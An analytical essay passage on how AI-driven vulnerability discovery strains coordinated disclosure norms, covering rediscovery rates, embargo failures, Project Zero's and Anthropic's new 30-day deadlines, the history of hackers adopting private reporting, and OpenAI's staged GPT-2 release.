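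| What the finder does | Day of the patch | Dangerous days at 6% a year | Dangerous days at ten finders in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sets a 30-day deadline | 40 | 10 | 12 |
| Sets a 40-day deadline | 40 | Under 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Sets a 90-day deadline | 90 | Under 0.1 | 17 |
| Sets no deadline | 200 | Under 0.1 | 71 |

When rediscovery is rare, a long wait does users almost no harm, and the only serious mistake is to publish before the vendor is ready. At Anand's rediscovery rate, users are worse off with no deadline than with immediate publication, and better off with a 30-day deadline that the vendor misses by ten days than with a 90-day deadline that it meets.

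That last comparison could reverse, because the table counts a day when one attacker knows about a flaw as equally harmful to a day when everyone does. An attacker who keeps the flaw secret may target only a few people, whereas publication lets anyone exploit it. If a day of secret knowledge does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a day of public exposure, the 90-day deadline does less harm than the missed 30-day one. The two camps in the current dispute over deadlines disagree largely about how these harms compare, although they rarely put it in these terms.

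Anand's case is also extreme. Many people can notice when a shop is giving its goods away, and he presumably told the story because the number was so striking. Finders also don't arrive at a steady rate. A staff member who sorted such reports told him that after someone uses an AI tool to find a flaw, a wave of nearly identical reports follows within days. If a hostile finder is likely to be in that first wave, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 removes less of the danger than the formula suggests.

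Broader evidence indicates that rediscovery has increased, but it is hard to turn into a rate. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bounty programme now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of that growth must come from the rise in reports of every kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wrote in a November 2026 post that it was seeing a higher rate of rediscovery as models improved. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the post but gives no figure. It seems fairly clear that rediscovery is rising, but much less clear whether a typical flaw now has one extra finder in a year or ten in six weeks, and the best deadline depends on that rate.

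### Half an hour from patch to exploit

After React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, released several security patches, Anand downloaded the source code changes and asked an AI model to help him write an exploit. He had a working one in 30 minutes. According to The Decoder, experienced people used to need days for this.

Anand is experienced, and React's source code is public, so a beginner working on a closed program would presumably take longer. But others have reported similar speed. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic's security team said in June that its model Claude Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and in the core of Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Attackers with far less money than a government or a large gang could afford that.

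A finder who withheld the details of a flaw for 30 days after a patch was assuming that most attackers would not try to work them out, or would need weeks to do so. Project Zero dropped that assumption in November 2026. It now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", according to Help Net Security. The team also thinks the old delay could mislead users into believing that a patched flaw was still secret.

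In *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, Anand concludes that the old disclosure arrangement worked because finding bugs was hard and writing exploits was harder, and that neither is true any longer. The title overstates his evidence. Fast exploits are a reason for users to install patches quickly and for finders to stop withholding details once a patch is out. They don't affect how long the vendor should have to produce the patch, because attackers have nothing to reverse-engineer until it is released. The vendor's deadline should depend on how quickly others are likely to rediscover the bug.

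### An embargo that lasted hours

In late April 2026, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw it had found with an hour-long AI scan of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A 732-byte script gave an attacker full control of nearly every version of Linux released since 2017. Within days, Iranian attackers were exploiting the flaw to take over servers.

A week later Hyunwoo Kim followed the approved process for a related problem, Dirty Frag. He agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that package Linux for users, so that they could prepare their patches together. Within hours, other people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

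In The Decoder's account, the embargo failed without a leak, because the people who published had never been part of it. Heeding CERT/CC's old warning that embargoes leak as more people join them would not prevent this kind of failure. Copy Fail may have made it more likely by drawing attention to that part of the kernel. If so, a similar flaw is especially unlikely to stay secret in the days after a serious one becomes public.

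Maintainers were already asking whether embargoes were worth the effort. On 28 April Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, told the oss-security mailing list that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find anything a researcher had found with an AI model, and to stop handling such reports in secret. He also worried that maintainers who asked an AI service to help with a fix might be disclosing the flaw, since the service could train on what they typed.

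Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, thought the second worry was small, because the lists allow embargoes of 14 days at most and training a new model takes far longer. On the first, he asked how the finder had found the flaw. Someone who pastes code into a small free model on a home computer has found something that thousands of others could find tomorrow, but a company that spends tens of thousands of dollars on computing time may be the only one to know about its discovery for a while. This is a better test than whether the finder used AI, though maintainers can't easily apply it because reporters seldom mention what they spent. The company's lead also shrinks as cheap models improve.

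Dahlman also argued that dropping the embargo turns every report into an emergency, which pulls maintainers off other work and slows the whole queue without producing a fix any sooner. He wanted to reserve emergency treatment for flaws that attackers were actually exploiting.

Three weeks later, Coopersmith (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that other maintainers receiving similarly large numbers of reports seemed to agree with Stanley, and linked to documents from the Linux kernel and three programs that look up internet addresses. GNOME considered publishing suspected AI reports immediately, as some projects had begun to do, but decided against it because it would put pressure on maintainers. Its 30-day rule applies to every report. Catanzaro had found that reporters seldom admit to using AI and that reports made without it had become rare, so a special rule for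 AI reports would have required maintainers to guess which reports used AI, and few reports would have been exempt.

### More reports than anyone can fix

Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for flaws, including Claude Mythos Preview, which it first released only to selected defenders. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to the findings. The count on 2 November 2026 was as follows.

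| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after such a review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had answered 71% of the reports and, to Anthropic's knowledge, patched 12% of the flaws. Some flaws were still unpatched only because they had been reported recently. The 3,225 reports that had no outside review may include false alarms that need no patch. The firms also count a flaw as real if somebody had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code.

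An earlier count helps show whether flaws lacked patches because patching was slow or because they had only recently been reported. In June the Atlantic Council found 1,596 reported flaws on the same dashboard, of which 97 had patches. Between June and November, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and learned of about 530 more patches, or one patch for every six or seven reports. The number of flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws already reported by June, at least 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than four months later, compared with the 60 unpatched flaws Project Zero published in a decade.

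A model can find a missing check in a photo viewer in minutes. A maintainer then has to work out whether the flaw is real, whether an attacker can reach it and whether somebody has already reported it. Someone has to write a fix that still lets people open their existing pictures, then test, release and describe it, and phone makers have to pass it on to their customers. Most of these steps need a person who knows the program well, and many open-source projects have only one or two such people. Anyone with money for computing time can search for flaws faster by running more copies of a model, but this doesn't give the project more maintainers.

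The shortage of people begins before a report reaches the maintainer. Anthropic says that human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report, and that some confirmed flaws are still waiting because nobody is free to handle them. In March it had promised, in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), to send reports no faster than maintainers could absorb them. The average of seven or eight reports per project understates the load on some maintainers, because the reports are spread unevenly and Anthropic is only one of many senders. Its partners with early access found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

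AI can also help write patches, and Anthropic attaches a suggested one where it can. Dahlman doubted that this would restore the balance. In simple tests he cited, models produced code that was both correct and secure only about half the time, so a maintainer has to check a suggested patch almost as carefully as the bug report. Josh Bressers, a specialist in coordinated disclosure, told ITPro that security teams were "well past the point of being able to 'patch faster'". ITPro, citing an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, reported that the year's count of vulnerabilities had by then reached 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025.

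In Arora and colleagues' model, a deadline works because the vendor could patch faster but prefers not to. If a maintainer has a hundred reports and only two free evenings, the threat of publication may change which flaw they fix first, but it can't give them more time.

### Thirty days

Two of the best-known finders nonetheless decided in November 2026 to give vendors less time. Project Zero announced its plan on the 13th, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, and Anthropic announced its own three days later.

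| Policy | In force from | Time before publication | Extra time for users after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | November 2026 | 90 days | None |
| Project Zero | 2 February 2027 | 60 days | None |
| Project Zero | 3 January 2028 | 30 days | None |
| Anthropic, high and critical flaws | 1 January 2027 | 30 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 1 January 2027 | 45 days | 30 days |

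Project Zero now counts from the date of the report, not the patch, as it did for a time from January 2020. If the photo viewer's vendor patches on day 10 of 30, its users have 20 days before the details come out, and if it patches on day 29 they have one. A vendor that delays therefore leaves its own customers less time to install the patch. Project Zero also chose the simple rule because it now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, and it could no longer keep up with arguments about whether each one counted as fixed. It dropped the grace period for the same reason.

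Anthropic used to wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, and 45 more after a patch. Under the new terms, it will also turn to an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not answered within 15 days, instead of 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical standards, which nobody can repair in a month. It gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that were already past the old deadline, and *AI 找漏洞太快*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that it will publish those still unfixed from 1 January. The deadlines won't cover findings that no human has reviewed. If many of the 3,225 reports sent without an outside check also had no human review, a large share of Anthropic's reports will have no deadline.

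Project Zero, unlike Anthropic, sets the same deadline for flaws of every severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it argues that a severe flaw harms users more than a minor one but that attackers are no more likely to find it. This argument holds for the dangerous days in the table, because a more severe flaw makes each day worse by the same proportion, whether the flaw is secret or public, so the best publication date stays the same. Anthropic's shorter limit for serious flaws still makes sense, because a maintainer who can't fix everything should fix those first. Project Zero needs such a rule less because it reports only flaws it considers serious.

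OpenAI responded to the same trend in the opposite way. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" because OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to fix properly. OpenAI kept the right to publish when the public interest called for it. The policy accounts for the burden on maintainers, which the dashboard suggests is necessary, but it predates the events of 2026 and does not account for rediscovery. Google's researchers had also tried letting vendors set the timeline for more than a decade, and abandoned that approach.

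Vendors' main worry about Project Zero's plan was that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. The team partly accepted this argument and chose to phase the change in over 14 months. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31.

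That can be true even though Anthropic knows of patches for only one flaw in eight. Project Zero sends fewer reports, all about serious flaws, and has a reputation for careful work, so a sensible maintainer deals with them first. The team acknowledges that some vendors do this and delay other finders' reports as a result. Its record therefore shows that 30 days is enough for a good report that gets priority, whereas Hutchins was talking about all the reports waiting to be handled. If every finder adopts the same deadline, no finder's reports will get priority any more. Project Zero would welcome that, since vendors would then have to rank flaws by their impact, but vendors would still have to leave some of the lowest-ranked flaws unfixed.

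GNOME may soon have nobody to track new vulnerability reports. Catanzaro had planned to stop on 1 November 2026, after six years in the job, and nobody had come forward to replace him when Linuxiac reported this. For a disclosure deadline to work, someone has to record the date, chase the maintainer and publish when the time is up.

### A clearing house for reports

The US government has tried to shorten the queue instead. Gold Eagle, which the White House created under Executive Order 14409, is a clearing house for flaws that AI models have found. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of War run it, and AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, it takes in AI-generated reports, checks that the flaws are real, removes duplicates, and decides which ones most need attention.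 It also tries to stop several organisations from scanning the same software. The results go to vendors through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon's existing platform for coordinated disclosure. People with ordinary reports should still submit them there.

A clearing house can usefully remove duplicate reports. If Anand and the ten earlier finders had all gone through one, the vendor would have read one report instead of eleven. The clearing house would also have known how many people had found the flaw, and so how urgent it was, which no single finder could know. A clearing house is also well placed to collect the data needed to replace guesses about rediscovery with a measured rate.

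But a clearing house also gathers many unpatched flaws in one place and shows them to more people. Critics raised the same objection to the EU's reporting rules. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties during an embargo, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include. Legal protection is also uncertain, because companies that share this kind of information rely on a 2015 statute to protect them from lawsuits, and that statute was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

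Gold Eagle doesn't write the patches. Nick Andersen, the acting director of the cybersecurity agency, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", which means fixing the flaws most likely to hurt critical systems first. An embargo on the remaining flaws only delays telling users about problems that nobody has had time to fix.

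## Why did a community that distrusted authority accept the norm?

Bugtraq's early members had little reason to wait for vendors before publishing flaws. In many hackers' experience, vendors denied that their products had flaws, and the authorities arrested hackers. USENIX (1999) attributed Bugtraq's appeal partly to a revolt against closed mailing lists of "so-called security experts". By 2010, Google's security team thought private reporting had become the more common practice.

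The explanation that best fits the dates is that finders kept the power to publish, so waiting for a vendor did not mean obeying it. Jobs, public credit, alarm about worms, money and the law may also have played a part. Several explanations can be true at once, but each leads us to expect something different.

| Explanation | Why a finder would wait | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
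| Power to publish | Waiting costs little if the finder can still publish when the vendor stalls | Finders accept terms with a way out and resist terms without one |
| Professional standing | Employers and clients want people they can trust | Hackers who want such work accept the norm, and those who scorn it refuse |
| Credit | Vendors and conferences name the patient finder | People who use traceable names wait more than anonymous ones |
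| Harm | Finders don't want to arm the authors of worms | Attitudes change after 2001, above all towards exploits |
| Money and law | Bounties reward private reports and lawsuits punish publication | Finders start to wait after bounties and legal threats appear |

### How norms spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) is a standard political science account of how norms spread, drawing on how states came to accept votes for women and limits on warfare. It divides the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, a few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade others, usually from an organisation that gives them an audience. In a cascade, many more adopt the norm quickly because they want to belong, to look legitimate or to think well of themselves. For example, 20 states gave women the vote in the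 82 years from 1848 to 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Once people have internalised a norm, they follow it without debating it.

The people who campaigned for norms on disclosing security flaws disagreed about what those norms should be. Levy and the L0pht persuaded people that flaws should become public. Rain forest puppy, Cooper, Hernan, Christey and Wysopal persuaded them to give the vendor some time first. Ranum went further, declaring himself "a hard-liner on professional ethics" in USENIX's magazine and urging readers to join him. They all had a platform, such as a mailing list, a response centre or the Black Hat conference.

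Campaigners for a new norm sometimes break the existing one on purpose, as the suffragettes did when they smashed windows of government buildings. Goerzen and Coleman describe a similar tactic among hackers in *Hacking Security*. The group Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a tool for controlling Windows computers remotely, with or without their owners' consent. After Microsoft issued a press release about the tool, the group replied in 1998 with a "morality alert" that invited the public to decide which side looked worse.

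The cascade is hard to date. The main organisations adopted versions of the norm over 14 years, starting with CERT/CC in 2000 and continuing with Microsoft, Google and the international standards bodies. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states have adopted it. Nobody keeps a list of the people who find vulnerabilities, so we can't say when a third of them had started to wait before publishing. It also matters who adopts a norm. A ban on land mines gained more from the support of France and Britain, which made the mines, than it would have from countries that had none. Microsoft's support mattered for a similar reason, because so many of the disputes were about its software.

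Finders have only partly internalised the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink expect professions to teach norms to their members, as medical training teaches doctors to value life. But *We need to talk* (2019), a paper for the Virus Bulletin security conference, criticised the industry for offering certificates in "ethical hacking" without asking candidates any questions about ethics. Finders and vendors also still argue about how long finders should wait before publishing a vulnerability.

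On the other hand, Finnemore and Sikkink treat people's justifications as evidence that a norm exists. The United States explained why it still needed land mines in Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if nobody had objected to them. Ormandy, Nightmare Eclipse and the N-central researcher all gave reasons for publishing as they did, so they evidently knew other people expected them to wait.

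These three stages describe the order in which people take up a norm better than they explain why people take it up. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars had no theory of why norms reach a tipping point when they do.

### Waiting without obeying

Suppose the finder of the photo viewer's missing check thinks the vendor is dishonest. If she reports the flaw through CERT/CC under its 2000 policy, the vendor can normally delay publication by 45 days at most, whereas if she promised to wait for a patch, it could delay for years. She can accept the 45 days without trusting the vendor or recognising its authority. The vendor also has a reason to hurry, because it knows the flaw will become public.

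Some hackers had been telling vendors about flaws long before this policy. Goerzen and Coleman write that hackers who went public in the 1990s would notify the vendor, and that vendors often dismissed the flaws as "theoretical". Publishing on Bugtraq was partly a response to that dismissal. If their account is right, these hackers already reported flaws privately and needed vendors to act on the reports.

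Weld Pond, a member of the L0pht, described that change at about the time it happened. In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, he wrote that he was impressed by how quickly Microsoft and Lotus had fixed the problems he reported, lately in only two weeks. He thought the large vendors had "adjusted to the reality of free unfettered speech" about security. Because vendors were responding this way, he thought it made sense to tell them before going public, and he said most researchers already did. Weld Pond was the handle of Chris Wysopal, who later co-wrote the 2002 draft.

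DEF CON keeps his column with the press coverage of its 2000 conference, held a year before Code Red. In 2000, Levy was calling full disclosure the accepted view. The two statements are compatible because a finder could tell the vendor first and publish everything later. Some people saw the delay as a tactic. A January 2000 comment on Slashdot's *L0pht gives FAQ of @stake merger* pointed out that holding a bug back let security people threaten a vendor with disclosure without posting the full exploit.

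Finders' responses to proposed terms also largely fit this explanation. Rain forest puppy's policy left the final decision to the finder, and supporters of disclosure objected to terms that required silence. When vendors took advantage of finders' patience, Google's team set a deadline for disclosure in 2010.

That last episode also counts against the explanation, because some vendors had been stalling for years and many of the finders affected must have kept waiting. Many bounty hunters now accept terms that restrict what they can publish. The power to publish therefore better explains why finders began to wait than why each of them continues. Perhaps patient finders benefit from impatient ones, since a vendor that can't tell which finder will publish has to take all of them fairly seriously.

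Weld Pond's account has weaknesses too. He didn't say how many researchers reported flaws to vendors before publishing them, and the L0pht had just become part of @stake, a company that had customers to win. The merger gave him a reason to make hackers sound cooperative, but less reason to say that vendors had improved because people could publish flaws.

Some vendors also see the arrangement as placing obligations on both sides. In an advice column, Cherepanova answered a letter from the head of cyber risk at a software company whose colleagues had called a researcher a villain for releasing exploit code. The letter writer said researchers found the company slow and dismissive, and asked whether companies have a duty to make it easier for people acting in good faith to behave responsibly. Under the bargain, a finder's willingness to wait depends on the company meeting that duty.

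### From handles to job titles

*From subversives to CEOs*, by Goerzen and Coleman, is the fullest history of how 1990s hackers became employable. It calls the Bugtraq mailing list a "trading zone", where people with addresses at NASA and MITRE discussed bugs with people writing from domains such as crimelab.com. A hacker who explained a flaw clearly could earn the trust of a system administrator who would never have spoken to someone they saw as an intruder. Hackers began to call themselves security researchers and to sort one another into white hats (who worked within the law), black hats (who did not) and grey hats (in between).

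Some also gave up their handles. One told Goerzen and Coleman that he knew early on that he wanted to work in the industry and "to be able to laud the things I had done".

They won this standing while openly challenging vendors. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released pwdump, a program that let anyone with administrator access copy a list of scrambled passwords out of Windows NT. Microsoft was selling NT as a more secure alternative to Unix, and it denied that the program exposed a flaw. That summer, Microsoft employees met three of their loudest critics for dinner in Las Vegas. One of them, Yobie Benjamin, called the dinner a "good first effort". Another, the L0pht's Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes because the company was "so not getting it". A couple of weeks later, L0pht members sent a long written attack on Windows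 NT to several mailing lists.

By 2002 Bill Gates was calling security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company hired some of its former enemies. A member of the L0pht summed up the new policy as "If you can't beat them, hire them". One of the hires, Window Snyder, had worked at @stake and went on to start BlueHat, a conference that brought hackers into Microsoft.

This history only partly supports the idea that finders waited in order to get jobs. These hackers became employable largely because they had embarrassed a large company, and a hacker watching them could have concluded that publishing flaws led to jobs. Once they had jobs, though, they had more to lose. A consultant who published a customer's flaw without warning would endanger the customer and probably the next contract. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that states unsure of their reputation are the most eager to adopt new norms,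 and hackers who had only recently become respectable were in a similar position.

Hiring also gave vendors staff who knew what finders wanted. Goerzen and Coleman write that hackers and vendors crafted coordinated disclosure policies together. Under these policies, details would come out after a fix, or if the vendor failed to take its responsibilities seriously. This fits the bargain well, because the hackers who helped write the rules could still publish without a fix if the vendor neglected its part. Working together may itself have helped. Finnemore and Sikkink cite an argument from the study of European integration that people who often share technical tasks come to trust one another. A finder and a vendor's engineer trying to reproduce the same crash share such a task.

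Some of the change may have come from new arrivals. In an interview for HackerOne's *Hacker AFK*, Jason Haddix recalls that many people moved into legal work once consultancies like the L0pht's would hire them, and that the DEF CON conference became "a touch softer". Attacks on web applications then drew in developers who had never been black hats and had no quarrel with vendors. If enough people like them joined, private reporting could become normal even if the older hackers distrusted authority as much as ever.

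Goerzen and Coleman's evidence is good but selective. They worked from archives and dozens of interviews, and a writer on the blog Shostack + Friends who was present for much of the period thinks they captured it well. But Coleman's summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle* describes how a "select group" of hackers secured their legitimacy. Hackers who did well by becoming professionals are probably easier to find and more willing to talk than those who drifted away or kept breaking into computers.

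### Does credit reward patience?

A finder who waits for a vendor to fix a flaw can be named in the vendor's security advisory, then give a conference talk about the flaw once users can install the fix. Both rain forest puppy and CERT/CC included credit in their disclosure terms in 2000. Vendors lose almost nothing by giving credit, and it suited people who were beginning to publish under their own names.

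But a finder who published at once could become just as famous. A columnist in Information Security Magazine (2001) asked how many people had launched their reputations "under the guise of full disclosure", and quoted Ranum's complaint that researchers looked for many vulnerabilities in order to disclose them. Fisher (2003) described researchers racing to find the next big flaw in Windows or Apache, which he called a recent phenomenon. A researcher who waited 45 days to publish might lose the credit to a rival who published sooner.

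Credit therefore encourages finders to wait only if the people giving it insist on waiting. A vendor can leave a finder who didn't wait out of its advisory, and a conference can turn down the talk. But Bugtraq's readers would learn the name of anyone who posted an interesting bug. Credit probably strengthened whichever norm a finder's audience already held. Credit helps explain how waiting spread after vendors and employers became an important part of that audience, but not how it started.

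### Worms, money and the law

The worms of 2001 to 2003 gave finders a moral reason to be careful. Finnemore and Sikkink report a theory that norms spread well when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the causal chain is short. They think this might explain why norms against smoking grew stronger once people learned that second-hand smoke harmed others. The worms mostly harmed computers rather than bodies, but they did harm bystanders. Before Code Red, a finder could see publication as a fight with a vendor that deserved it, but afterwards it was harder to ignore the owners of the infected machines.

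Levy's dispute with Culp showed that the causal link was less clear. The dates don't fit well either. InfoWorld's *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack* (2000) reported that part of the security industry was already attacking full disclosure in August 2000, and RFPolicy and CERT/CC's deadline date from that year.

The worms also did not persuade CERT/CC to keep flaws secret for longer. In NewsFactor's *Full disclosure*, from autumn 2001, Hernan defended the 45 days as a "middle line in terms of time" and said that withholding vulnerabilities was in nobody's best interest. He also wanted a compromise on how much detail to publish, since the average network administrator probably had no use for the "nuts-and-bolts". The worms are a better explanation for changes in attitudes to publishing exploits, such as Litchfield's second thoughts after Slammer, than for changes in attitudes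 to waiting before disclosure.

Vendors began to pay regularly only after private reporting was common, so money did not start the practice. Bozzini (2023), in *How Vulnerabilities Became Commodities*, argues that bounties turned ethical hacking into labour and information about flaws into something to sell. That describes what companies did once the norm existed, and it gives little reason to think that hackers first accepted the norm for pay.

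The law had an earlier but less direct effect. Goerzen and Coleman place the move towards publishing after a wave of arrests in the mid-1990s, and list the absence of "the prospect of prison" among the attractions of a security job. The arrests made it riskier to break into other people's computers but didn't make it illegal to post a bug on a mailing list. They may therefore have pushed some hackers into research without giving them a reason to wait before publishing what they found.

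A vendor that threatened legal action over publication could end up embarrassed. During the Black Hat conference in 2002, Hewlett-Packard (HP) wrote to SnoSoft, a group of researchers, and accused it of breaking copyright and computer crime laws after someone publicly posted an exploit for a flaw SnoSoft had found. PCWorld's *HP, Bug-Hunters Declare Truce* reports that HP apparently backed down after its own employees, outside researchers and others flooded its chief executive with email complaining that strong-arm tactics would curb research into vulnerabilities. This is one case, and Cisco got further against Michael Lynn three years later, but HP's threat seems to have united people in defence of researchers.

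### Who is missing from the consensus?

Finders who report a flaw or publish it without warning leave a public record, but those who sell it to a broker usually don't. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) described a mature market in which a hacker could make a lot of money, make less and behave morally, or "go fully black". By its account, even the idea of selling vulnerabilities had been highly controversial a decade earlier. Selling had become more acceptable in the same years that vendors and researchers seemed to be agreeing on private reporting.

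Leaving out finders who sell vulnerabilities or keep quiet about them can make agreement look much stronger than it is. In an invented example, 60 of 100 finders report privately, 5 publish at once, 15 sell and 20 keep quiet. We can see only the 65 who report or publish, and 92% of them follow the norm, compared with 60% of all 100. Nobody has reliable real numbers, so any claim that most finders wait applies only to those who report or publish.

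The other sceptical argument is that vendors absorbed the movement. Goerzen and Coleman think that many hackers "lost their oppositional edge" when they joined the industry. In *Ethical Hacker*, Jaloyan (2023) sees hackers and corporate security departments separating again, partly because hackers fit badly into companies with hierarchies and rules. Jaloyan expects a gradual return to secrecy and a revival of the grey market.

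*The regimes of ethical hacking* (2025) traces the change from full disclosure to coordinated disclosure and then to bounties, and attributes it to complicated dealings between hackers and companies rather than simple co-optation. The history of deadlines supports that view. Project Zero is shortening its deadline, but if vendors had taken over completely, we would expect finders to give them more and more time.

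The best-known disclosure deadlines now come from teams at large technology companies, which have lawyers and can withstand a vendor's anger. An independent bounty hunter may have signed away the right to publish. Finders as a group still have the power to publish that made waiting acceptable in 2000, but many individuals have much less of it than rain forest puppy did.

### Comparing those who accepted with those who refused

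The anti-security hackers are a useful comparison because they had similar skills to the people who accepted coordinated disclosure, dealt with the same vendors and could also have published whenever they liked. They refused both full and coordinated disclosure, so the power to publish can't have been enough to persuade everyone to accept coordinated disclosure. They also looked down on professional work. *true hacker apostasy*, a 2002 post to the Full Disclosure list, said that corporate testers who called themselves ethical hackers were mostly not hackers, because "you either hack, or you don't".

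The two groups also wanted to do different things with vulnerabilities, so the wish for a career may not explain why they diverged. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable III 4* (2024) summarises an essay in which Goerzen treats anti-security as a response to an industry that threatened both to co-opt hackers and to eliminate the vulnerabilities they wanted to exploit. Someone who plans to exploit a flaw has no reason to report it, with or without a job offer. Rain forest puppy and Guninski make a better comparison because both were willing to publish. Rain forest puppy waited for vendors that kept in touch, while Guninski barely waited at all, and neither man's choice depended on a bounty.

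Car makers fought researchers for longer than most software companies did. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded a London court to block a paper about a weakness in the chips that stop thieves from starting cars. The researchers had told the chip's maker months earlier, and the paper did not come out until 2015. If the bargain explanation were right, treatment like this should have led car security researchers to publish before telling the companies.

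In 2015 two of the best-known security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed that they could take control of a Jeep over the internet. Miller had once held up the "No More Free Bugs" sign, but he and Valasek had been sharing their work with the Jeep's maker for about nine months, and the company released a fix before their Black Hat talk. Miller had learned his trade in software, and he seems to have kept its custom of reporting flaws to the maker before publishing them, though carmakers had done little to earn it. Habit and professional standing seem important here, but the fixed date of the talk also limited how long the company could delay.

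The closest thing to an experiment is CERT/CC's policy change in October 2000, when it added a disclosure deadline but continued to withhold exploits. If the deadline mattered most to finders, those who had given up on CERT/CC, as Todd had, should have started to return. Testing this would require counting reports from independent finders before and after the change, and adjusting for the rapid growth in reports of every kind.

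### What was necessary?

Finders seem to have needed two conditions to accept the norm voluntarily. They had to be able to publish if the vendor did nothing, and enough vendors had to respond that publication was usually unnecessary. Without the ability to publish, a finder who distrusted vendors would have had to rely on their goodwill. And if vendors had continued to dismiss flaws as theoretical, waiting would only have delayed publication. The two conditions were also connected, since the prospect of publication was one reason vendors responded.

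Finders in China wait without having kept the power to publish, but they do so because the state requires it. China is therefore a weak counterexample, since private reporting under force is little evidence of what people would accept voluntarily.

Jobs and credit helped the norm spread, and probably did more than anything else to make waiting to disclose part of being a professional. The worms made publishing exploits harder to defend. Bounties and safe harbours later brought in more people.

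This ranking rests mostly on the order of events and on what participants said about their motives. This is decent evidence that bounties weren't the original cause, but weaker evidence that the power to publish was indispensable, because we can't observe how the 1990s would have gone if finders had no mailing lists. Separating the effect of jobs from that of credit is even harder, because the same few hackers won both, often in the same years and for the same bugs.

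## What happened when AI researchers first borrowed the norm?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then mainly a research lab, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version and published a much smaller one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Over the next seven months three other teams released similar models, and they also appealed to ideas from computer security, but to justify publishing.

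### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an article for several paragraphs from its opening. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

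OpenAI admitted it wasn't sure it had made the right decision. It knew some other researchers could reproduce the model, but it thought withholding the weights would limit how many did so and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It set no release date and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it settled on a staged release of four versions with different numbers of parameters, or weights.

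| Month in 2019 | Released to everyone | Still held back |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The three larger models, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million, plus sample outputs from all four sizes | 774 million and 1.5 billion, shared only with partners |
| August | 774 million | 1.5 billion, shared only with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion, plus a program for detecting its output | None of the models |

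Four research partners studied the larger models during the wait. Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories, and the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect its output.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement that OpenAI drew up for partners. A partner couldn't pass the model on, and had to report progress every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It also needed approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The developer therefore had the final say over publication, whereas in software the person who finds the vulnerability usually does.

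When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, it cited a Cornell survey that had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI thought the last increase was small enough to make release more acceptable. But a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can keep releasing slightly more credible models without ever finding a reason to stop.

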